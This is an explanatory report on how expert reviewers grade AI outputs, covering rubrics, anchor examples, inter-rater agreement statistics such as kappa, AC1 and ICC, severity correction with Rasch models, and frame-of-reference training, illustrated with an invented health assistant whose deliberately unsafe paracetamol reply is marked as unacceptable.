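# Calibrating human expert review of AI outputs: consistency between graders and the cost of high-consequence review

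## What expert review of AI outputs is

In expert review of AI outputs, people with professional knowledge judge what an AI system has written or done. For example, a doctor rates a chatbot's advice to a patient, or a lawyer rates a model-drafted contract, against stated criteria. Organisations that build or deploy AI use these judgements to compare systems, decide whether one is fit for use, and stop bad outputs before anyone acts on them. Expert review is slow and expensive, and two experts who read the same output often give it different scores. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to choose which outputs are worth reviewing and get the experts to apply the same standard.

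### Code, models and people

Code can grade an output when someone can specify in advance what a correct one looks like. For example, it can compare a number with the known answer or run tests on software the AI wrote. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the testers fixed this and other faults and put fewer constraints on the software through which the model worked.

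An AI model can also do the grading. It reads the output alongside written criteria and returns a score, so it can grade free text, where two good answers may not share a sentence. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up model graders on four sets of tasks that experts had already graded. The simplest set-up, a single rubric, did best. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-experts and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. This is a strong argument against paying non-experts to grade at scale, but a much weaker one against paying experts, because the experts' scores were the standard of comparison.

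The remaining option is a person, called a grader. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, chooses by the form of the answer. He uses code when the correct answer has a canonical form or can be checked by running a program. When valid answers differ in content and presentation, he adds a model grader with a rubric and keeps human review as its reference. One output may pass through all three. Code could confirm that a medical reply includes an emergency number, a model grader could score its clarity, and a clinician could judge whether the advice is safe.

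### When a person is needed

Open-ended work has no answer key. Anthropic gives the example of research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and a market scan has to meet a different standard from a scientific paper. Sometimes the profession has not settled on a standard. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. There was no universal guideline on what a chatbot must do, so the developers drew on research, clinical guidelines, advisories from professional bodies, and comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. A model grader can apply a standard like that once it exists, but somebody with clinical authority still has to decide what goes into it.

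Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the worry is that model graders will miss errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI-written answers to medical questions and had another model plant a single error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Model graders then scored both versions against the rubrics of three published medical benchmarks. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a subset of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet the model graders most often gave both versions the same score. Even on HealthBench, where the scores separated the versions best, the original beat the flawed copy only about 60% of the time (counting a tie as half a win; chance is 50%).

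The problem was mostly the rubrics' coverage. A criterion catches only errors its writer foresaw, and wrong doses come in too many forms to list. A clinician who reads the whole reply can notice an unlisted error. Better automation may narrow this gap. Farrow and colleagues also had a program check the claims in 380 tied pairs against outside evidence. It flagged the planted error in roughly 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the unaltered answers. Without an independent check, nobody could tell how many of those flags were wrong, so a person would still have to sort them.

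Experts are also needed to check the model graders. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians scored an early batch of simulated conversations that a model grader had also scored. The model grader gave the top mark in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. On a suicide-safety test, a grader that lenient would pass chatbots that clinicians would fail, and its scores alone could not have revealed the leniency. The developers then reworked the rubric. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, agreement between a model grader and the consensus of three clinicians was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

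### Rubrics, anchor examples and calibration

This report's running example is an invented assistant that answers patients' health questions by text. Clinicians grade its replies as strong, weak or unacceptable. We assume that one review takes ten minutes and costs $20, and that 0.3% of the replies it sends to patients are unacceptable.

A patient writes that they took two 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets for a cold an hour ago, and asks whether they can also take a cold-and-flu sachet now. Here are three invented replies.

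| Level | Reply | What places it there |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Not yet. Many cold-and-flu sachets also contain paracetamol, so check the box. If yours does, wait until at least four hours after the tablets, and have no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours from everything you take. If you have already had more than that, get urgent medical help, even if you feel well." | Names the danger, gives a limit the patient can use, and covers the case where the harm has already begun |
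| Weak | "Some cold remedies don't mix well with painkillers. Read the leaflet, and ask a pharmacist if you're unsure." | True and unlikely to hurt anyone, but leaves out the shared ingredient, the limit and the wait |
| Unacceptable | "Yes, that's fine. The sachet treats congestion and the tablets treat pain, so you can take both together every four hours until you feel better." | A patient who followed it could take an overdose |

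The unacceptable reply is as fluent as the strong one and more reassuring. But some sachets contain 1,000 mg of paracetamol, so a patient who followed the reply's advice could take 2,000 mg every four hours and exceed the daily limit with the third dose. If clinicians averaged their marks for tone, clarity and safety, they might rate the reply as middling, so the worst fault has to set the level.

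VERA-MH works the same way. Its levels are close to those of the running example: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm (with a further option for conversations that show no sign of risk). Its developers turned the rubric into a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, with the most severe faults first (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). On each dimension of safety, the first fault the grader finds determines the rating, and a chatbot gets the top level only if the grader finds none. The paper reports that this format made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the model grader. For the paracetamol reply, a clinician would first ask whether a patient who followed it could come to serious harm, and would ask what was missing only if the answer was no.

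A rubric consists of the written criteria and the score levels. Graders may still interpret words such as "serious harm" differently, and anchor examples reduce those differences. An anchor example is an output that experts have already reviewed and given an agreed score, to show graders what that score means. The three replies above could serve as anchors once several experienced clinicians had agreed on their levels. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the American organisation that runs many large examinations, recommends that anchors cover the different kinds of response found at each level, including odd ones that are hard to score. It also warns that an anchor without a clear consensus score can mislead graders.

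Calibration means training graders to apply the same standard, through practice on anchor examples and feedback on their scores. (In forecasting, it means how well stated probabilities match how often events happen.) Educational testing has long used the same basic routine. *Training Packets*, from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), describes the routine for a national school assessment. The trainer reads the question and the description of each score level aloud, takes the scorers through the anchor papers, and then moves on to practice sets.

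### Sample review and pre-release review

Clinicians might grade the assistant's replies to estimate how good the assistant is. This is sample review, and they need to read only some of them. Or they might check a particular reply before the patient sees it, which is pre-release review.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a small sample review, in which a practising clinician read a model's replies to 56 heart-related prompts and judged 35 of them (62.5%) ready for a patient. Because the sample is small, the confidence interval is wide, from about 49% to 74%. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, and a stricter clinician might have passed fewer of the same 56 replies.

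The cost of reviewing a sample depends on how precise the estimate needs to be, and hardly at all on how many patients use the system. On the assumed figures, 200 reviews take 33 hours and cost $4,000 whether the assistant sends ten thousand replies a month or ten million. The cost of reviewing every reply before release, however, grows with the number of replies. Reviewing a thousand replies takes 167 hours of clinicians' time and costs $20,000, and on average clinicians should stop three of the thousand.

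Sample review and pre-release review also fail in different ways. Sample review easily misses rare faults. If 0.3% of replies are unacceptable, a random sample of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the sample comes from live traffic, any bad reply in it has already reached a patient. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week, and notes that monitoring live systems generally has the same weakness, because users encounter problems first. Pre-release review can prevent that harm, but only if the clinician spots the fault, and a hurried clinician may approve the double dose. It also makes the patient wait, even when the clinician is careful, which matters if the question was about chest pain.

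### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

Suppose two clinicians trained in the early 2000s, when the standard advice was to keep infants at high risk of allergy off peanuts until age three. Guidelines now recommend introducing peanuts early because doing so lowers the risk. An AI assistant gives a parent the old advice, and both clinicians grade the reply as strong. Their agreement (how often they give the same output the same score) is perfect, but their accuracy (how close their grades come to the correct score) is poor because the reply contradicts current guidelines.

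Comparing the two clinicians with each other will never expose a mistake they both make, because an error shared by all raters produces no difference between their scores, as ETS notes in a footnote. Finding the mistake requires a reference score from outside the pair, usually the consensus of a group of senior experts. This check is better but imperfect, because the senior experts may have trained in the same years and could make the same mistake.

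Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs, rather than differences between gradings. It can be low even when agreement is high. Two clinicians who waved every reply through unread would agree every time. Because only 0.3% of replies are unacceptable, they would also be right 99.7% of the time about which replies to let through. Their grades would still be worthless, since a dangerous reply would get the same grade as a good one. (This is one reason why researchers prefer agreement statistics that correct for chance.)

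Some differences between gradings follow a pattern. Severity is a grader's tendency to score consistently lower than colleagues. Drift is a shift over months in the standard that one grader or a whole panel applies. When two graders differ too widely on an output, another judge, usually a more experienced one, settles the score in a process called adjudication.

Graders' scores can be highly reliable without measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. For coherence, both groups' average scores had respectable reliability, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the two sets of averages were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 for coherence and no higher than 0.07 on any of the four qualities rated.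 The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written the summary. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and had no detectable link to the system, so they were of little use for telling a good summariser from a bad one.

It is not known why the two panels disagreed. They differed in procedure as well as expertise, because the experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again and the crowdworkers did not. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right. But the crowdworkers' reliability was 0.83, so anyone who had hired only them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

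## How agreement between graders is measured

Two clinicians grade the same practice batch of 100 replies from the health assistant. Their trainer included more bad replies than patients would normally see to make sure the clinicians encounter some. For now, the only decision that matters is whether to accept a reply or reject it as unacceptable.

| | Second clinician rejects | Second clinician accepts | Total |
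|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician rejects | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First clinician accepts | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The graders made the same decision on 94 replies, but they agreed on only two of the eight that at least one of them rejected. The common statistics weight these two facts very differently.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of outputs both graders graded the same, divided by the number graded. Here it is (2 + 92) / 100 = 94%. It measures how often a second clinician would have made the same decision. But graders who reject very few outputs will agree most of the time, however they choose which ones to reject. If each clinician had picked five replies to reject at random, both would reject a given reply with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would accept it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree 90.5% of the time.

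Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far graders get beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the practice batch, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. The clinicians disagreed on 6% of replies, which is 63% of the 9.5% expected by chance.

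Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Sampling error matters more than the arbitrary bands. For the practice batch, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.77, which is wide because so few replies drew a rejection from any grader. Even a larger panel can leave a wide interval. In a worked example by Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal, and kappa is 0.45 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67.

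### Why rare failures pull kappa down

Kappa depends on how common bad outputs are as well as on how good the graders are. Suppose two clinicians each reject 80% of unacceptable replies and 2% of acceptable ones, and their mistakes are independent. In a batch where half the replies are unacceptable, they agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0.63. In live traffic, where 0.3% are unacceptable, the same clinicians agree 96% of the time and kappa is 0.08. Kappa is low in live traffic because nearly all the replies are good and the clinicians would agree on almost as many by chance. Perfect agreement would be only about four percentage points above chance, and a few mistaken rejections are enough to lose most of that difference.

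Critics call this the kappa paradox. It appears in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which three domain experts checked annotations from a model-based pipeline. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067 because they marked nearly every annotation correct. The paper also reports a PABAK of 0.853. PABAK is a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories. In that case it equals twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement.

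The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative to kappa. He objected that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats graders as if they decided every case at random, and assumed instead that they guess on some cases and are certain about the rest. AC1 keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the two graders reject. This term never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as rejections become rarer. In the practice batch it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

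The next table compares the practice batch with three other invented batches of 100. The last column gives agreement on rejections, which is the chance that when one clinician rejects a reply, the other does too.

| Batch | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice batch: each rejects 5, both reject 2 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Balanced batch: each rejects 50, both reject 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
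| Each rejects 5% at random (expected values) | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Each rejects 5, never the same reply | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

When failures are rare, clinicians who pick their rejections at random can get an AC1 of 0.90, and clinicians who never agree on a dangerous reply can get 0.89. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain why in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. AC1 uses 2π(1 − π) as the agreement expected by chance, where π is the rejection rate. For two independent graders with the same rejection rate, this is actually the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is small when failures are rare.

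Defenders of AC1 usually cite cases where kappa looks absurd. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. All three agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities in 84% of cases, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. The paper recommends always using AC1, but its own counts suggest otherwise. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four times and six times. Given the 84% agreement, this implies that nine trials received at least one vote for "community" and only one of them received two. AC1 was high even though the evaluators could not reliably identify the rare kind of trial, a failure reflected in the low kappa.

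The choice of statistic can also change the verbal label given to agreement. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two raters with a senior rater on 1,170 decisions. The kappas were 0.63 and 0.71, which are "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The AC1 values for the same decisions were 0.89 and 0.93, which are "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to using that scale for AC1 because Landis and Koch made it for kappa.

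Kappa depends on both the graders' skill and how rare failures are, and no choice of chance correction can separate the two. A low kappa therefore does not show that the graders are bad. In the live-traffic example, each clinician catches four in five dangerous replies, which might be worth paying for. However, most of the replies they reject are acceptable, and when one clinician rejects a reply, the other rejects it only about 10% of the time.

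It helps more to report agreement on each decision separately:

Agreement on rejections = 2 × (replies both reject) / (first grader's rejections + second grader's rejections)

In the practice batch this is 4 / 10, or 40%. The same formula for acceptances gives 184 / 190, or 97%. Percent agreement is an average of the two, weighted heavily toward acceptances, so the 94% is a poor measure of agreement on the replies that could hurt someone. Gaps this large also occur among real clinicians. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, average agreement was 0.97 on the absence of a finding but 0.25 on its presence.

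Even agreement on rejections leaves open who was right about the six disputed replies, which only a reference score can settle.

### Ordered levels and larger panels

In the three-level rubric for the assistant's replies, confusing strong with unacceptable is a worse disagreement than confusing strong with weak. Ordinary kappa treats both alike. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the distance between the levels:

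Weighted κ = 1 − (average cost of observed disagreements) / (average cost expected by chance)

With linear weights, a two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement. With quadratic weights, which are common for rubric scores, it counts four times as much. For example, suppose three pairs of clinicians each grade 100 replies. Every clinician rates 60 replies strong, 20 weak and 20 unacceptable, and every pair disagrees on 20 replies.

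| Where the pair disagrees | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement on "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak | 0.64 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Strong or unacceptable | 0.64 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Weak or unacceptable | 0.64 | 0.84 | 50% |

Weighted kappa is lower for the pair of clinicians who confuse strong replies with unacceptable ones. But it is 0.84 both for clinicians who agree on every dangerous reply and for clinicians who agree on only half of them. The standard weights treat every step between levels as equal, whereas in this rubric only the step between "unacceptable" and the level above it decides whether a patient sees the reply. A team could set its own weights, or also report agreement on "unacceptable".

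On scales with more levels, being off by one level matters less. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a model grade 100 chatbot conversations on four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness. The model matched the reference level exactly in 38% to 58% of cases but came within one level in 85% to 93%.

Cohen's kappa and its weighted form compare two graders who have both read everything. Clinicians on a larger panel often read different, overlapping parts of a batch. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

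α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed figure compares grades of the same output, while the expected figure compares grades drawn from the whole batch regardless of output. Alpha therefore measures how much closer together two grades are when they concern the same output. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics for language research, alpha works with any number of graders, can be calculated when some grades are missing, and suits categories, ordered levels or numbers if the analyst picks a matching measure of distance. With two graders and two categories, alpha stays close to kappa (both are 0.37 for the practice batch), so it has the same trouble with rare failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together for this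 reason.

### The intraclass correlation and the sources of error

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates reliability:

ICC = (variance between outputs) / (variance between outputs + error variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has two main versions, and a paper should state which it uses. If one clinician always scores exactly one point below another, a *consistency* ICC is 1 because it ignores fixed differences between graders, while an *absolute agreement* ICC is lower because it counts them as error. A consistency ICC is enough for ranking two assistants if the same clinicians grade both. When a reply must reach a pass mark and any available clinician may grade it, absolute agreement is needed.

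In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical, and divide it into three kinds. *Level noise* comes from differences in severity between graders. *Pattern noise* comes from graders reacting differently to particular kinds of case, as when a clinician is harsh about drug doses but lenient about missing references. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might give the same reply a different score after a night shift.

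Suppose clinicians score replies from 0 to 10, with these invented variances:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between replies | 4 |
| Severity (level noise) | 1 |
| Stable grader-by-case differences (pattern noise) | 2 |
| Within-person variation (occasion noise) | 1 |

One clinician's score has an absolute agreement ICC of 4 / (4 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 0.50. If she regraded the batch a month later, her two sets of scores would correlate at 0.86, because she would repeat her own pattern. Her scores would correlate with a colleague's at only 0.57, so a grader can be consistent with herself and still differ from her colleagues. Separating occasion noise from the stable pattern requires some people to grade the same outputs twice, and most studies don't include repeat grading.

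*Precision in the Face of Noise* describes Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's formula, in which mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors. The two clinicians who approved the outdated peanut advice shared a bias, which an ICC would not show.

The ICC also depends on which outputs people grade. If the assistant improved and the variance between its replies fell from 4 to 1, the same clinicians making the same errors would have an ICC of 0.20 instead of 0.50. Kappa falls for much the same reason when failures are rare. Vanbelle and colleagues note that Cohen's kappa comes very close to an ICC for yes-or-no decisions on more than about 20 cases.

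Generalizability theory, from educational measurement, extends this arithmetic to any number of sources of variation. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, writes a rater's score for an essay as an overall mean plus seven effects: the student, the essay prompt, the rater, the three pairings of these, and a remainder. A first study estimates the variance of each effect, and the analyst uses these estimates to work out how reliable the scores would be under other designs.

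*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example in which two raters score people on three tasks. Reliability is 0.74 for ranking the people and 0.68 for judging their absolute level. With the same variances, doubling the raters to four would raise the ranking figure to 0.78, but doubling the tasks to six would raise it to 0.82. The same reasoning applies to comparing AI systems, with systems in place of people and prompts in place of tasks, so it may be better to have clinicians grade more prompts than to have the same prompts graded twice.

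Severity is the easiest grading error to see, but it can be a small part of the total error. *Cutting costs of multiple mini-interviews* attributed 8% of the variance in scores from a medical school's 2009 admission interviews to severity, and 48% to the combination of random error and differences in how raters judged particular candidates. Overall differences between candidates accounted for only 12%.

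Grant reviewing gives a similar impression. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, the applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% was left over. These figures describe how far each score lay from the average for its application, so they do not measure severity directly. But both studies suggest that training everyone to the same average strictness would leave most disagreement in place. (Researchers have also analysed the variance of physicians' grades on HealthBench.)

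Studies that measure noise do not always calculate it in the same way. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) began with a formula for pattern noise based on the spread of the average label from case to case. They pointed out that this formula counts real differences between sentences as noise. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, it gives 0.49 rather than zero. They proposed a version that is zero when everyone agrees. The noise they found was large enough to shift ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 percent.

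### From one grader to a panel

Averaging several people's scores reduces error. The real differences between outputs stay the same, while independent errors partly cancel, so the error variance of an average of *k* graders is that of one grader divided by *k*. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses this in terms of *r*, the reliability of a single grader:

Reliability of the average of *k* graders = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

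If one clinician's reliability is 0.50, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, three reach 0.75, and four reach 0.80. Each extra clinician adds less than the one before, and whether the third or fourth is worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be. The extra grades have to come from different people, because one clinician's severity and personal pattern would not average out across her own scores. With the variances in the table above, averaging four scores from the same clinician would raise reliability only from 0.50 to 0.55.

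When individual graders are less reliable, a good panel needs more of them and so costs more. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer ICCs for grant applications between 0.17 and 0.37. To reach an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a funder would need 6 reviewers per application if the single-reviewer ICC were 0.37, and 15 if it were 0.17.

Papers often publish only the reliability of a panel's average. Anyone who plans to have one clinician check each reply needs the figure for one clinician, and the formula also works backwards. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* graders:

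Reliability of one grader = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

For a panel of three clinicians with an ICC of 0.75, individual reliability is therefore 0.75 / (3 − 1.5) = 0.50. The conversion also makes panels of different sizes comparable. In Narayanan's reanalysis of news summaries, panel reliability for coherence was 0.83 for the five crowdworkers and 0.79 for the three experts. The crowdworkers' panel was more reliable because it was bigger, since individual reliability was 0.49 for a crowdworker and 0.56 for an expert.

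The formula assumes graders make their errors independently, but those experts had seen one another's first-round scores before rating again. If seeing those scores made their new ratings more similar, 0.56 overstates how reliable one expert would be alone. Shared errors, like the one about peanuts, also make the formula overstate reliability.

### Correcting grades for severity

When different clinicians grade different replies, some replies get a strict grader by bad luck. The many-facet Rasch model tries to remove that luck by estimating each grader's severity and each output's quality together. For two neighbouring levels on the scale, say weak and strong, it assumes:

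log(probability of the higher level / probability of the lower level) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, ρ is the grader's severity, and τ is the threshold between the two levels. Suppose a reply has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are both 0. A clinician of average severity (ρ = 0) choosing between "weak" and "strong" would call it strong 73% of the time, and a clinician with a severity of 1 would do so 50% of the time. Software searches for the values that best fit all the grades at once. A "weak" from the severe clinician then lowers the estimate of a reply's quality less than a "weak" from a lenient one.

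This works only if the graders' assignments overlap. If one clinician grades all of assistant A's replies and another grades all of assistant B's, nobody can tell whether lower scores for one assistant reflect a stricter clinician or worse replies.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to a dataset that OpenAI collected while training AI to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. There were 6,312 ratings, and the summaries came from 19 sources. Most were AI models trained in different ways, but the sources also included human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

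The raters did not agree closely. On 371 summaries with at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Exact agreement on factual accuracy was 68.5%, partly because so many of the ratings were 7s.

For each source, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted one model that did not account for differences between raters and one many-facet Rasch model. The Rasch model included a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater, so it could capture *centrality*, the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit leaves the middle only for a much better or much worse summary, so the thresholds lie far apart. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write the opposite in one place, but they treat a wide spread as the sign of centrality in their results.) Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly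 severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed strong centrality.

The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, a model called T5 led the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers, and T5 fell to third. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the new leader's rise to severe raters and to Rater 10's tendency to score near the middle of the scale. They conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to pick the wrong system.

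That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a rater who was equally severe towards every source would lower all 19 scores, which should not change their order much. The change in ranking must come largely from something else, such as gaps in the overlap or raters who were harsher on some sources than on others. It could also come from the method, because the two researchers could not estimate a single model with all the sources. They fitted each source separately, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

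The correction also assumes that the four criteria measure one underlying quality, and that nothing else links a summary's scores on them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked both assumptions and found them roughly satisfied, though four criteria are too few for a strong test. The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every output and does not change during the batch. Drift or fatigue would violate this assumption. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic and proposes a more flexible model.

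Checking how well the grades fit the statistical model can be useful even if nobody corrects a score, because it can reveal a faulty scale even when raters agree. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models rated social media comments on a ten-question scale for hate speech. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, which suggests good agreement. But the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order, a sign that the answers did not work as five successive steps.

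The greatest risk of using the Rasch model in high-stakes review is that it measures a grader's severity only relative to the other graders. Suppose one clinician rejects more replies than her colleagues because only she remembers that cold-and-flu sachets can contain paracetamol. The model would class her as severe and raise its estimates for the replies she rejected. Before anyone applies the correction, an expert should read those replies and check whether she was right.

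## Experiments on training graders with examples

Training is meant to reduce differences between graders before they score, whereas the many-facet Rasch model corrects for them afterwards. Most experiments on training come from workplace psychology, where researchers wanted managers to judge employees more accurately, and a few come from essay marking. Frame-of-reference training, in which graders practise on examples and then learn what scores experts gave those examples and why, has the strongest evidence.

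### How frame-of-reference training works

A session for clinicians who grade the health assistant could go like this:

1. The trainer defines each dimension the clinicians will score, such as safety, completeness and clarity, and reads the score levels aloud.
2. The trainer shows replies at each level and points to the words that put them there.
3. Each clinician scores a new reply alone.
4. The group compares scores. The trainer then reveals the reference score and the reasons for it, and the clinicians discuss where theirs differed.
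5. The clinicians score another reply, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the practice reply is the one that tells a patient to take the tablets and the sachet together every four hours. A clinician rates it "weak" because one extra dose of paracetamol would probably do no harm. The trainer explains that the reference score is "unacceptable" because the grade must reflect what happens to a patient who keeps following the advice. The clinician already knew the safe daily dose, but she has now learned how to apply that knowledge to the rubric's levels.

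That reply is also good practice because it is clear and friendly but dangerous, so a clinician has to score safety separately from clarity. Trainers in several of the experiments below used a similar mixed case, a person who was above average on some dimensions and below average on others.

*Teaching raters to see*, a guide for educators in the health professions, divides a grader's work into recognising the relevant behaviour, interpreting it against the rubric, and turning that interpretation into a rating. It recommends frame-of-reference training for interpreting and rating. A clinician who misses a dangerous sentence in an AI output has a problem with recognition, and may need to practise spotting faults before she practises grading them.

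Written descriptions of the levels may not be enough, even for specialists. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* tested such descriptions with professional search-dog handlers. At least some handlers needed more than the descriptions, and the paper suggests they might benefit from discussing the levels and seeing examples of each.

### Why warnings about errors are not enough

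An older method, rater error training, warns graders about suspicious patterns in their scores, usually leniency, central tendency and halo (letting one strong impression decide the score on every dimension). The trainer defines each pattern and shows graphs of it. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) reviews the experiments that turned researchers against this method.

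In 1978 Bernardin found that students with more error training produced fewer of these patterns when they rated their instructors. Two years later Bernardin and Pence checked whether the ratings were also more accurate. They randomly assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training. The students then rated two instructors on 13 dimensions, and the researchers compared their scores with those of an independent group. Students with error training showed less leniency and halo, but they were less accurate than students with no training at all. (The independent group's scores served as the reference, though Raczynski notes that the paper does not say what qualified that group to set it.)

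Pulakos found much the same in 1984. In that study, 108 students watched recordings of managers dealing with employees, and their ratings were compared with those of experts. Students given only error training spread their scores most widely across the dimensions and were the least accurate. Those given only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate.

This is probably because the patterns are often correct. If 997 of every 1,000 replies are acceptable, an accurate clinician will accept nearly all of them. A clinician who has learned to distrust long runs of good marks may reject good replies to break up a run. A reply that is excellent on every dimension should also get top marks on every dimension, even though that looks like halo. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley argued for replacing error training with teaching graders the rubric, showing them examples and letting them practise.

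Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested both methods again. Psychology students watched a half-hour video of an office worker and rated the worker's performance before training, just after it and a month later. Three experts had agreed on an overall score of 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the average distance between the students' overall scores and the experts' score.

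| Training | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rater errors | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Careful observation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All of the above | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Error training raised the students' average score on a quiz about rating biases from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'. The training did no visible harm as part of the combined course, which also gave students a shared standard.

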